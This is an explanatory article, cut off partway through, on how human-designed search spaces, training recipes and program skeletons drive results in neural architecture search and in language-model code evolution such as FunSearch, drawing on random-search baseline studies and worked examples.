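# Human-designed search spaces and evaluators in neural architecture search and language-model program search

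## Background: the parts of an automated search and who supplies them

Automated design in machine learning uses a computer to propose many versions of a model or program, score each one and keep the best. Its most prominent form in the late 2010s was neural architecture search (NAS), which automates the choice of a neural network's structure. More recent systems, the best known being FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, use a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and separate code to score each attempt.

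From 2019 on, a number of researchers argued that neural architecture search (NAS) owed much of its success to the people who decided which networks it could choose from, and rather little to the methods for choosing. That doubt carries over to language models that search for programs by rewriting code. People still supply much of what surrounds the model, even though it seems freer than NAS because it can in principle write any program instead of choosing from a fixed set. To judge how much the human contribution matters, one has to examine each part of the system.

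### Networks, training and scores

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each connection has a strength, or weight, and that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Training does not ordinarily change the architecture, which consists of the number of layers (the depth), the kind of computation in each layer, and the way the layers connect, so someone has to choose it beforehand. In a fully connected layer, for instance, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional layer slides a small pattern detector across an image, so it detects an edge or a curve wherever one appears.

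A hyperparameter is any setting that someone chooses before the run. The standard example, also used in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Depth is also a hyperparameter, and some researchers treat NAS as a kind of hyperparameter tuning. In *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2022) accept the overlap but point out that ordinary hyperparameters mostly vary independently. A new learning rate, for example, does not change which batch sizes are available. In an architecture, which is a graph of operations, a choice in one place can add or remove options elsewhere.

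A network can fit its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training. The network's score on these is the validation score, which an architecture search optimizes. A search that compares thousands of designs on the same validation examples may favour designs that happen to suit those examples, so careful researchers keep a separate test set for the final result only.

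### Search space, evaluator, search procedure

Nearly everyone in both fields writes down the same problem:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} f(a)$$

$A$ is the search space, the set of candidate designs or programs that the system can propose, and $a$ is one of them. The evaluator $f$ is the code that runs a candidate and returns its score. The formula defines $a^*$ as the candidate with the highest score but doesn't specify how to find it. The search procedure is the rule that decides which candidate to try next. It can rarely try them all, since common NAS search spaces contain from a few thousand architectures to more than $10^{20}$.

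Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divided the field along these lines. Their name for the scoring part is the "performance estimation strategy", because so much work goes into cheap estimates of a score that would otherwise take a full training run. In NAS, the evaluator has an optimisation of its own inside it. In terms of loss, a measure of error that one wants to be low, White and colleagues write

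$$\min_{a \in A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

For each architecture $a$, training aims to find the weights $w^*(a)$ with the lowest error on the training examples, and the evaluator measures the trained network's error on the validation examples. This definition takes the search space, dataset, training pipeline and computing budget as given, so the search determines only $a$.

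An evaluator can be short. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) includes one that is about twenty lines long, for candidates that are small learning programs. It runs the candidate's setup code, then goes through the training examples one at a time, collecting a prediction for each before giving the candidate the right answer so that it can adjust. It then runs the candidate on the validation examples, where the candidate only predicts, and returns the average error. The person who writes the evaluator decides which data to use, how long a candidate may learn and which kind of error to measure.

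The simplest search procedure draws candidates at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to guess which untried candidate is most worth testing. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. At each step it takes one or more of the better ones as parents, copies them with a small change, such as an extra layer, scores the copies, adds them to the population and drops some old or weak members.

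The parts are not always clearly separate. "One-shot" NAS methods train a single oversized network that contains every candidate as a sub-network, and White and colleagues caution that scoring and searching are tied together in these methods. The parts are well separated in systems that run one candidate at a time.

### What the choice of search space does

Suppose a person wants a network that sorts small photographs into categories, and leaves two decisions open: the depth (2, 4 or 8 layers) and the layer type (fully connected or convolutional). That makes six candidates. Here are made-up validation scores for them, in per cent correct.

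| Layer type | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Convolutional | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The best possible result is 90, and a perfect search procedure will find it. If the person had allowed only fully connected layers, the best possible result would have been 55, however good the search procedure. The search also can't find networks outside the table. If a convolutional network with 16 layers would score 93, the search would miss those three extra points because the number of layers is capped at 8.

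The choice of $A$ also determines how well one does without any search. A random pick from the six candidates scores 65 on average. If the person, who knows something about images, removes the fully connected row and the two-layer network, two candidates remain. A random pick now averages 85, and the best score is still 90. A reported score of 90 from the narrowed space is real, but the search procedure has added only 5 points to the random average. In the full table it would have had to add 25 to reach the same score, so the person supplied the other 20 by removing four candidates.

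This is sensible for anyone who mainly wants a good network soon. But Elsken and colleagues note that it introduces a human bias, which may keep the search from finding building blocks beyond what people already know.

Random drawing gets stronger with repetition, and the amount of help again depends on $A$. In the full table, the better of two different random picks averages 76, and the best of three about 82. As a rule of thumb, White and colleagues say, $k$ random draws will on average reach the top $100/k$ per cent of a space. What that is worth depends on how common good designs are. If a share $p$ of the candidates is good, then $k$ draws include at least one good candidate with probability

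$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If one design in five is good, ten random draws will include at least one good design 89 per cent of the time. If only one in a million is good, about one set of ten draws in 100,000 will include one. Real and colleagues criticised earlier automated machine learning on similar grounds, because its designers had built search spaces "dense with good solutions", where the search method made little difference. Good solutions are sparse in a very general space, so a better search method can make more difference there.

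Changing $f$ while leaving $A$ alone changes the goal but keeps the same candidates. Suppose the person also cares about speed and has the evaluator subtract three points per layer. The convolutional networks now score 64, 68 and 66, so the four-layer network wins.

### When the candidates are programs

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, usually including a great deal of code. Given a description of a task and some existing code, it can write a new program. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) describes code evolution as a process in which a system starts from some program and repeatedly prompts a language model for improved versions. The prompt usually includes earlier programs that the system has selected for a mix of high scores and variety. One of the paper's test problems is to fit a set number of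 circles into a unit square, without overlap, so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. The program outputs the circles' centres and radii, and an evaluator can easily check that the packing is valid and add up the radii.

*DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) states the problem as finding the program $p$ in a space of programs $\mathcal{P}$ that maximises an evaluator $R(p)$, which is the formula above in different notation. The paper also lists three ways this $\mathcal{P}$ differs from a table of settings: programs vary in length, so the space has no fixed number of dimensions; there is no natural notion of which programs are neighbours; and a candidate may itself carry out a search when it runs. A fixed-list search covers a predefined list of settings and their allowed values, so one can count the candidates before starting. No such list exists under free code editing,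 where the model may change any line of a designated file.

When a language model writes the candidate programs, the search space $A$ is in practice a good deal smaller than the set of all programs. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, write $X$ for the space of runnable programs and $\mathcal{W} \subset X$ for the part that matches what the model has learned about plausible algorithms. They point out that using the model to write candidates restricts the search to $\mathcal{W}$. Nobody defines $\mathcal{W}$ explicitly, but people shape it through the code the model was trained on, the prompt, and the choice of which file the model may edit. It is hard to tell by inspection how much $\mathcal{W}$ limits the search on a given problem.

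The model can also take over much of the search procedure when it works as an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. Such an agent can edit the file, run the evaluator, read the score and choose its next experiment.

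*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an inner loop, in which the system generates, runs and scores candidates, from an outer loop, in which a person frames the objective, sets constraints and interprets the results. The formula describes only the inner loop. It assumes a problem formulation, meaning a way of turning a question into objects to search over and a number to optimise.

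The same mathematical question can often be formulated with different search spaces. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) give the example of finding a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. One can search over graphs by adding and removing edges, or search a very different space, that of programs that output graphs. Searching over programs may help because many of the orderly objects that mathematicians look for can be described in short code.

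### Three claims that often run together

The claim that people are still responsible for the success of an automated system can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that people set the goal. Someone chose to maximise accuracy on a set of photographs, for example, or the sum of a set of radii. This is true of any system whose evaluator a person wrote or approved. But a client can ask an architect for a four-bedroom house without designing it, and likewise we can infer little about how much of the work a system did from the fact that people set its goal.

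Another possible explanation is that people restrict the candidates. Readers can often check this by looking in the setup for restrictions such as a list of layer types, a cap on depth, or parts of a program that stay fixed. According to Gideoni and colleagues, the developers of a code-evolution method or experts in the subject typically design the search space, the domain knowledge in the prompts, and the evaluation by hand. But a restriction can be harmless. If networks deeper than eight layers did no better on the photographs, the cap at eight would not hurt the result or help explain it.

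The strongest claim is that people's restrictions account for most of the gain. Establishing this requires an experiment that runs the elaborate search procedure and a very plain one on the same $A$, with the same $f$ and the same budget, and measures how far apart their results are. Reading the setup is not enough to show how much the restrictions contribute. A high final score is not enough either, since the best result is 90 in both the full table and the narrowed one.

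Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, recommend two simple baselines. Random sampling draws a single candidate and returns it, so its expected score is the average of the whole space. Random search draws many candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best. If random sampling comes close to the elaborate method, the search space and training pipeline account for most of the result. If random sampling does poorly but random search does well, the gain came from trying many candidates, and the elaborate rule for choosing among them added little. Early NAS work seldom allowed this comparison; *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reported that existing papers did not compare adequately with random search.

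The equal budget matters more than it may seem. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, warn that comparing only the best network from each of two efforts can mislead, because whoever tries more designs will tend to find a better one even when both draw from the same space. (In the invented table, going from two random picks to three is worth about six points.) To judge a space, they propose sampling many designs from it at random and looking at the whole spread of errors,

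$$F(e) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[e_i < e],$$

which is the fraction of the $n$ sampled designs whose error $e_i$ falls below $e$. In a space where almost anything works, $F$ climbs steeply at low errors. That is a property of the space, and one can measure it without running a clever search at all.

Even in a clean comparison, the size of a gain depends on the baseline. In the photograph example, the person's crossing-out accounted for 20 of the 25 points between a blind pick from six candidates and the best network. The shares could be quite different if the gain were measured from the best network that people had previously built by hand. Code evolution adds a further difficulty, because holding $A$ fixed means giving both procedures the same language model, prompt, initial program (the working code from which the search starts) and editable file. Changing any one of these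 alters which programs the model is likely to write.

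## What architecture search showed about hand-designed search spaces

Researchers need a shared search space to compare an elaborate search procedure fairly with a plain one. A few such spaces emerged in NAS around 2018, when much of the field switched from searching over whole networks to searching over cells. A cell is a small network module that the search designs once and a human-written template repeats until the network is deep enough. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) traces the idea to hand-made networks, many of which repeat a fixed structure.

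### The NASNet cell

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues introduced the NASNet search space in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017). They wanted a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but searching on ImageNet directly would have taken too much computation. So they searched for a good cell on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and then stacked more copies of that cell for the bigger images.

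A cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it. It then grows by five blocks, and each block takes five choices:

1. Pick one of the results available so far (an input of the cell or the output of an earlier block).
2. Pick a second result in the same way.
3. Choose an operation to apply to the first.
4. Choose an operation to apply to the second.
5. Choose whether to add the two outcomes together or lay them side by side.

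Any results that no block uses become the cell's output. The operations come from a list of thirteen: eight kinds of convolution, four kinds of pooling (which summarises each small patch of the image by its average or largest value) and the identity, which passes its input on unchanged. The team picked these because they were already common in published image networks.

The search designs two cells, a normal cell that preserves the image's height and width and a reduction cell that halves them. The template stacks runs of normal cells with reduction cells between them. Zoph and colleagues describe the overall architectures as "manually predetermined". People set the length of the runs (four or six cells on CIFAR-10), the width of the first layer, and the rule that layer width doubles whenever the image shrinks.

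They searched using reinforcement learning, in which a second network, the controller, proposes cells and is trained to make proposals like its high-scoring ones more likely. The search took four days on 500 graphics processors (GPUs). The resulting network classified 82.7 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. The team also tried random search in the same space. After short training runs, the best network from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point ahead of the best from random search. This gap was smaller than in earlier NAS work, and Zoph and colleagues took this as a sign that the space was constructed well enough for random search to do reasonably well.

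### Counting the DARTS space

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, kept the cell and the template but shortened the list of operations to eight: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, the identity, and "zero", which means no connection. They also replaced the search procedure. Trying cells one at a time is slow, so DARTS starts with every operation present on every connection, in a weighted mixture:

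$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the list of operations, $x$ is the input, and a larger $\alpha_o$ gives operation $o$ a larger share of the mixture. Because the shares vary smoothly, gradient descent, the usual method for training network weights, can adjust them to lower the validation loss. When the search ends, each node in the cell keeps its two strongest connections, with the strongest operation on each. The search took about four GPU-days, compared with 2,000 for NASNet.

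One can count the possible cells by hand. A cell has four internal nodes, and each takes two inputs. The first node can use only the cell's own two inputs, the second can also use the first node, and so on, so node $k$ chooses two of $k+1$ sources, which gives $k(k+1)/2$ possibilities. Each of the two connections then carries one of seven operations, because zero drops out of the final cell. The number of cells is therefore

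$$\prod_{k=1}^{4} \frac{k(k+1)}{2} \times 7^2 = (1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10) \times 49^4 = 1{,}037{,}664{,}180,$$

or about a billion. The normal cell and the reduction cell vary separately, so the whole space holds about $10^{18}$ networks (some of them duplicates that differ only in how one labels the nodes).

These are all variations on one kind of network, however. Before the search began, people had already fixed:

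- the eight operations, including details such as applying each separable convolution twice in a row;
- the number of nodes per cell and the number of inputs per node;
- the wiring between cells, where each cell takes the outputs of the previous two;
- the depth, which is 8 cells during the search and 20 in the final network, with reduction cells one third and two thirds of the way through;
- the width of the layers;
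- the whole training recipe, from the learning rate to several tricks against overfitting that earlier researchers had found useful.

The DARTS paper reports its own random search baseline. On CIFAR-10, the best of 24 random cells had a test error of 3.29 per cent, compared with 2.76 per cent for the DARTS cell. Liu and colleagues rightly call this a significant improvement, but they also note that random search was competitive, which they say reflects the importance of the search space design.

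### Random search with a proper budget

Twenty-four cells is a small sample. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar gave random search roughly the same computing budget as DARTS. They used the DARTS search space and the standard tests CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank (PTB), a collection of text on which a model predicts the next word. The score on PTB is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the real next word a higher probability.

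The first method was random search with early stopping. It draws cells at random, trains each for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter and trains those four times as long, repeating the process up to a maximum of 300 passes per cell. It evaluated more than 300 cells on PTB and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The second method used weight sharing, the basis of the one-shot methods, in which all candidates take their weights from a single large network. At each training step, it picks a random cell and updates only the weights that cell uses. After training, it scores thousands of random cells with the shared weights and retrains the best one from scratch.

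The table compares these with DARTS and with ENAS, an earlier method that combined reinforcement learning with weight sharing. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | CIFAR-10 test error (%) | PTB test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, small sample (24 cells for images, 8 for text) | 3.29 | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85 | 55.5 |
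| ENAS (rerun) | 2.91 | 58.6 |
| DARTS (as published) | 2.76 | 55.7 |
| DARTS (rerun) | 2.78 | 55.9 |

Most of the apparent advantage of the elaborate methods on PTB disappeared once random search had a fair budget. Li and Talwalkar say that random search with early stopping matched ENAS on CIFAR-10, but they base this on the best of ten training runs, which had an error of 2.85 per cent against a published 2.89 for ENAS. The ten runs averaged 3.03. Random search with weight sharing did better, though repeat searches were somewhat worse than the first. A second search on PTB reached a perplexity of 56.5, and six on CIFAR-10 averaged an error of 2.92 per cent. DARTS therefore kept a lead of roughly a tenth of a percentage point on CIFAR-10.

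In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared search methods with random sampling, a weaker baseline than random search because it draws a single architecture blindly. They ran ENAS, DARTS and a third method called NAO ten times each, from different random starting points, and trained the resulting networks in full. They then did the same with randomly drawn cells. On PTB, the random cells averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1, against 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. On CIFAR-10, the random cells averaged 96.4 per cent accuracy, and the three methods averaged between 96.6 and 96.9.

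Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods do about as well as a random choice. This seems right for text but slightly too strong for images, where ENAS and NAO beat random sampling by their own statistical tests, though by less than half a percentage point. Still, a search that takes days of computing ought to beat a single random choice by more than that.

The broadest of these studies is by Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. They took eight NAS methods and five image datasets. For each pair they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same search space, and trained all sixteen with the method's own recipe. Their measure is the relative improvement

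$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_m - \text{Acc}_r}{\text{Acc}_r},$$

where $\text{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched networks and $\text{Acc}_r$ that of the random ones. Both come from the same space and recipe, so the advantages of a good space cancel out.

The 40 results range from −3.44 to 2.87 per cent and average about 0.14 per cent. The searched networks were worse than the random ones in 13 cases and showed a gain above 1 per cent in only seven. One method, PDARTS, beat the random networks on all five datasets, so the results are not pure noise, but its largest gain was 1.2 per cent.

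### Where the accuracy came from

Yang and colleagues noticed that the random baselines of the eight methods differed from one another by much more than any method gained over its own baseline. They suspected that the training recipes were responsible, so they trained eight random cells from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with ten recipes, ranging from a plain one to one with every trick then popular. Accuracy rose by over three percentage points from the plain recipe to the full one, while the largest gain from any search method on the same dataset was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random cells reached 98.15 per cent, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

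The NASNet results contain an earlier hint of this. One of the tricks is cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each training image. In Zoph and colleagues' table, cutout lowers the error of the largest NASNet from 2.97 to 2.40 per cent. The best hand-designed network in that table had an error of 2.86 per cent without cutout and 2.56 per cent with it. NASNet therefore held the record only with cutout, and cutout changed its error more than the choice between the two designs did.

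Yang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varies among cells in the DARTS space. They drew 214 cells at random and trained them all fully. Accuracy averaged 97.03 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 96.18 to 97.56. The published DARTS error of 2.76 per cent is an accuracy of 97.24, within one standard deviation of the random cells' average.

This explains why random search is so strong here. If all the designs in a space are ranked on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), a random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, and the best of $k$ draws lands on average at $1/(k+1)$. As a rule of thumb, then, $k$ draws reach about the top $100/k$ per cent. On average, 24 draws reach the top 4 per cent, and 700 reach roughly the top seventh of one per cent. The rule holds in any search space, good or bad, but the difference in accuracy between the top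 few per cent and the rest varies from space to space. In the DARTS space, a single random draw already gives an accuracy of about 97.0 per cent on average, and 213 further draws raised that by half a point. A perfect search procedure could add more only if the space contains exceptional cells that 214 draws missed.

Random variation in training obscures even these differences. Yang and colleagues trained each of 32 cells twice, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and other chance events. Accuracy differed between the two runs by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39, and the ranking of the cells changed considerably.

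The list of operations is unlikely to be the human decision that mattered most. Yang and colleagues replaced it with a deliberately crude one, made up of plain convolutions and two kinds of pooling, and trained 56 random cells from the new space. The distribution of accuracies shifted by only 0.18 points. They think the carefully engineered cell structure is very likely what makes the space work. This is an inference, because they did not test a space without cells, but they did find that the number of cells, which a person picks, affected accuracy much more than the choice among random cells.

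### Designing the space directly

If the space matters this much, researchers could improve the space and keep the search procedure simple. *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (Xie, Kirillov and colleagues, 2019) took this approach. NASNet and DARTS search over the wiring inside a small cell. Xie and colleagues used a random graph generator, a short recipe for producing random networks of connections, to wire much larger stretches of the network, and gave every node the same operation. One generator arranges the nodes in a ring, links each to its neighbours, and then redirects some of the links at random. Networks from the best generator averaged 79.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.1 for ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network that needs a similar amount of computation. People chose the generator and its few settings, the node operation, and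 the division of the network into stages. They did not search for a good wiring, and almost any wiring the generator produced was good.

Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) went further in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, which introduced the RegNet family of networks. They started with a loose space of about $10^{18}$ networks, each with four stages and four settings per stage, such as depth and width. They drew 500 networks at random, trained each briefly, and plotted the spread of errors using the function $F(e)$ given earlier. Then they added a restriction, drew again, and kept the restriction if the spread stayed the same or improved.

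Some restrictions, such as making all the stages share two of the settings, simplified the space but left the distribution of errors practically unchanged. Others, such as requiring later stages to be wider than earlier ones, also reduced the errors. The final space is defined by six numbers instead of sixteen and contains a few hundred million networks. For a given network size, the team drew 25 random settings from this space and kept the best.

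RegNet is good evidence that a well-chosen space can make an elaborate search procedure unnecessary. People did the searching themselves, using random sampling. They looked at the plots, guessed which rule might help, tested it, and wrote what they learned into the definition of the space.

### Where the search procedure does matter

The comparisons in the DARTS space support the strongest earlier claim about that space, which is that people's choices of template and recipe account for most of the final accuracy and the search procedure adds a little. They don't support the broader claim that search procedures are useless.

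One problem was that the search methods had a bad evaluator. ENAS, DARTS and NAO all relied on weight sharing, and Yu and colleagues tested whether shared weights rank candidates correctly. They built a space of 32 cells for text, trained each cell ten times on its own, and compared this true ranking with the ranking under shared weights. The two rankings were unrelated in this space and only weakly related in a larger space of image cells.

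That larger space was NAS-Bench-101, a public table of 423,624 cells with their accuracies after ordinary training. The table lets researchers compare a search method that uses shared weights with the same method using correct scores. ENAS's chance of beating random search on the same budget rose from 7 per cent with shared weights to 90 per cent with correct scores, and NAO's rose from 62 to 92 per cent. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points for ENAS and by 0.5 for NAO. So inaccurate scores from shared weights were part of the reason NAS methods performed poorly in 2019, and in this space a search method with correct scores usually beats random search.

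*Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points the same way. After training and comparing 2,000 cells from NAS-Bench-101, random search reached an average test accuracy of 93.66 per cent, compared with 94.18 for the best cell. That half-point gap is about as large as the gain from 214 draws in the DARTS space.

The other reason is that the DARTS space is unusually uniform. *Can Weight Sharing Outperform Random Architecture Search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared a weight-sharing method with random search on progressively larger and harder spaces for ImageNet and object detection. The results depended on the problem, but weight sharing did substantially better than random search on some of the large, realistic problems. In their survey of NAS, White and colleagues also conclude that random search does poorly in large, diverse spaces, though they still recommend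 it as a baseline.

*AutoML-Zero*, by Real and colleagues, is the extreme case. It searches over small learning programs, each with three functions for setup, prediction and learning. Each function is a list of instructions such as adding two numbers, taking a sine, or multiplying a matrix by a vector. There are no layers and no ready-made instruction for gradient descent. Starting from empty programs, evolutionary search found linear models, and later a two-layer neural network that trains itself by gradient descent. Evolution beat random search, by a wider margin on harder tasks.

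People still made many choices in *AutoML-Zero*. They decided that a program has three functions and a memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. They picked some 65 instructions and limited program length and memory size. They also chose the kinds of mutation, the training tasks (small two-category problems made from shrunken CIFAR-10 images) and the evaluator. These choices are much less specific than "stack twenty cells", and none of them provides a working network in advance. Searching such a broad space took an amount of computation that Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, call prohibitive. The system mostly rediscovered what researchers had known for decades.

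None of the experiments covered here measures the total contribution of the human-designed space. Each holds the space fixed and varies the search procedure, so it shows only how much the procedure adds within that space. Measuring the space's contribution would require testing the same procedure in a much wider space with the same computing budget. *AutoML-Zero* searched a much wider space, but on problems too small for its results to be compared with NASNet's.

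### Wider spaces and machine-written spaces

Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) tried a middle way in *einspace*. Their search space is a grammar, a set of rules for building networks out of basic operations. The rules define how to split a signal, process the parts and merge them again. A search can apply these rules repeatedly, with no template that fixes the network's depth or repeats a cell. The space contains both convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, so a search can in principle move from one family to the other.

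Random search of einspace did much worse than the best searches on two of three classification tasks. Jeong and colleagues collected published results for 1,000 random draws from einspace, which gave errors of 12.99 per cent on Language, 69.10 per cent on CIFARTile and 38.54 per cent on Chesseract, where the task is to predict the outcome of a chess game from a board position. The best einspace searches reached 2.08, 37.24 and 38.14 per cent.

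One can't credit all of it to the search procedure, though, because several of those searches began with a network that people had designed. Ericsson and colleagues found that such a starting point helps. When evolution in einspace started from WideResNet, a hand-designed network, it improved on that network's published scores in seven of ten varied tasks and did worse in the other three. In a wide space, human knowledge can come in through the starting point instead of the template. People also design the grammar, and Jeong and colleagues observe that such spaces shift the manual effort from designing architectures to designing grammars.

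Much recent NAS work stays within narrower limits. According to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), most methods that follow the DARTS approach still search only for a cell, to keep the problem manageable. The method in *Neural Architecture Search by Learning a Hierarchical Search Space* (Javan Roshtkhari, Toews and Pedersoli, 2025) learns the order in which to explore a space that people wrote. It groups architectures with similar outputs so that the search can discard a poor group early, but it adds no new candidates. Using a language model doesn't automatically widen the space either. In *PhaseNAS* (2025), a language model proposes the networks but must pick all the components from predefined groups.

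In AgentNAS, a system by Jeong and colleagues, a language model designs the search space. The model first proposes and tests up to 160 networks and keeps the best as a seed. It then divides this network into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. An ordinary NAS method searches the combinations, again with up to 160 evaluations. People write the prompts and set these limits, but they don't list the operations or design the template.

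The 2019 finding also holds in this machine-written space. Random search and evolution performed about equally well, each winning on three of six tasks. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the space matters more than the search algorithm, and they support this by comparing random search in their space and in einspace. The table also gives the seed network's error before the slot search began.

| Task | Random search in einspace, 1,000 draws (% error) | Random search in the AgentNAS space, 160 draws (% error) | AgentNAS seed network (% error) |
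|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 12.99 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| CIFARTile | 69.10 | 11.28 | 11.20 |
| Chesseract | 38.54 | 33.51 | 33.84 |

The gap between the two spaces is very large on the first two tasks, but nearly all of the advantage came from the seed network, which was already about as good as anything random search found around it. The comparison shows that, as one would expect, sampling near a good network works much better than sampling from a vast general space. It doesn't show that the model is good at writing search spaces from nothing. In a fairer test, where both spaces started from the same published network, the machine-written space gave clearly better results on two tasks and slightly worse results on three.

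Over ten repeats of the whole process, using evolution to search the slots improved significantly on the seed network in three of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, for example, the average error fell from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. There was no significant gain on the other three tasks.

In one of those three, a fluid-flow problem called Darcy Flow, a machine-written space limited the search just as a human-written one can. Jeong and colleagues had three language models design seed networks for the problem, and all three chose the same general type. In the space that Claude Sonnet wrote, every alternative for the most important layers used the same basic mechanism, so the search could not try a different one there and found no improvement. Claude Opus's space included one module that worked differently, and the search selected it and reduced the error.

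## What people write for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Code evolution doesn't need a list of alternatives, as even AgentNAS does, but people still set its limits. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), people choose which code the model may rewrite, and they write the rest themselves.

### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known results concern cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of $n$ entries that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to all zeros. The vectors are added entry by entry modulo 3 (so 2 + 2 makes 1). In two dimensions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Once 22 is included, they no longer do, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 00. The largest cap sets among the nine two-dimensional vectors have four members.

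Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 of them. Checking a proposed cap set is easy, but there are far too many possibilities to try them all. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) puts the number in eight dimensions at around $3^{1600}$.

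People wrote nearly all of the program that FunSearch works on. In shortened form:

```
evaluate(n):
    return the number of vectors in solve(n)

solve(n):
    give every vector v the score priority(v, n)
    capset = empty
    while some vector is still allowed:
        v = the allowed vector with the highest score
        forbid v, and every vector that would sum to
            zero with v and a member of capset
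        add v to capset
    return capset

priority(v, n):      # the model rewrites only this
    return 0
```

The `solve` function is greedy, meaning it always takes the best-scoring vector available and never undoes a choice. It belongs to the program skeleton, the human-written part that stays fixed. The language model rewrites only `priority`, which initially gives every vector the same score. Ties go to the vector that comes first in numerical order.

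Even that useless first version produces a respectable cap set before the model has written any code. It picks exactly the vectors that contain no 2, because every vector with a 2 completes a forbidden triple with two earlier ones. In eight dimensions, this gives $2^8 = 256$ vectors, just over half the previous record.

The skeleton also prevents a bad priority function from producing an invalid cap set, because `solve` excludes every vector that would break the rule. In the slides *FunSearch*, Fawzi (2026), one of the system's developers, calls the choice of a good skeleton "crucial", both because of this guarantee and because the model doesn't have to reproduce routine code.

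The skeleton also rules out many programs, because it scores each vector in advance, regardless of which vectors are already in the set. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, says in the slides *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics* that the team needed to search "a very restrictive class of functions". The team tried letting the priority depend on the current state of the cap set, but got no better results.

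How well a priority function works also depends on the `solve` function that uses it. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) give the example of building a large graph with no cycles of length four. In order of priority, one version of `solve` adds edges to an empty graph, while another removes edges from a graph that starts with every possible edge. A priority function that works well with the first could be terrible with the second, so the person who writes `solve` also determines which of the model's priority functions count as good.

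### One turn of the loop

FunSearch keeps its programs in ten separate populations, or islands. One turn goes as follows:

1. The system picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and, among programs with identical scores, shorter code.
2. It builds a prompt in which the weaker program appears as `priority_v0` and the better one as `priority_v1`, followed by the first line of an empty function named `priority_v2`.
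3. The language model writes the missing function. It produces four versions for each prompt.
4. An evaluator runs each version inside the skeleton, with a limit of 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory, and discards any that crash or run over.
5. The versions that work go back to the same island with their scores.

To make the draw in the first step, the system groups programs that have the same scores on every test input. It chooses group $i$, whose overall score is $s_i$, with probability

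$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}.$$

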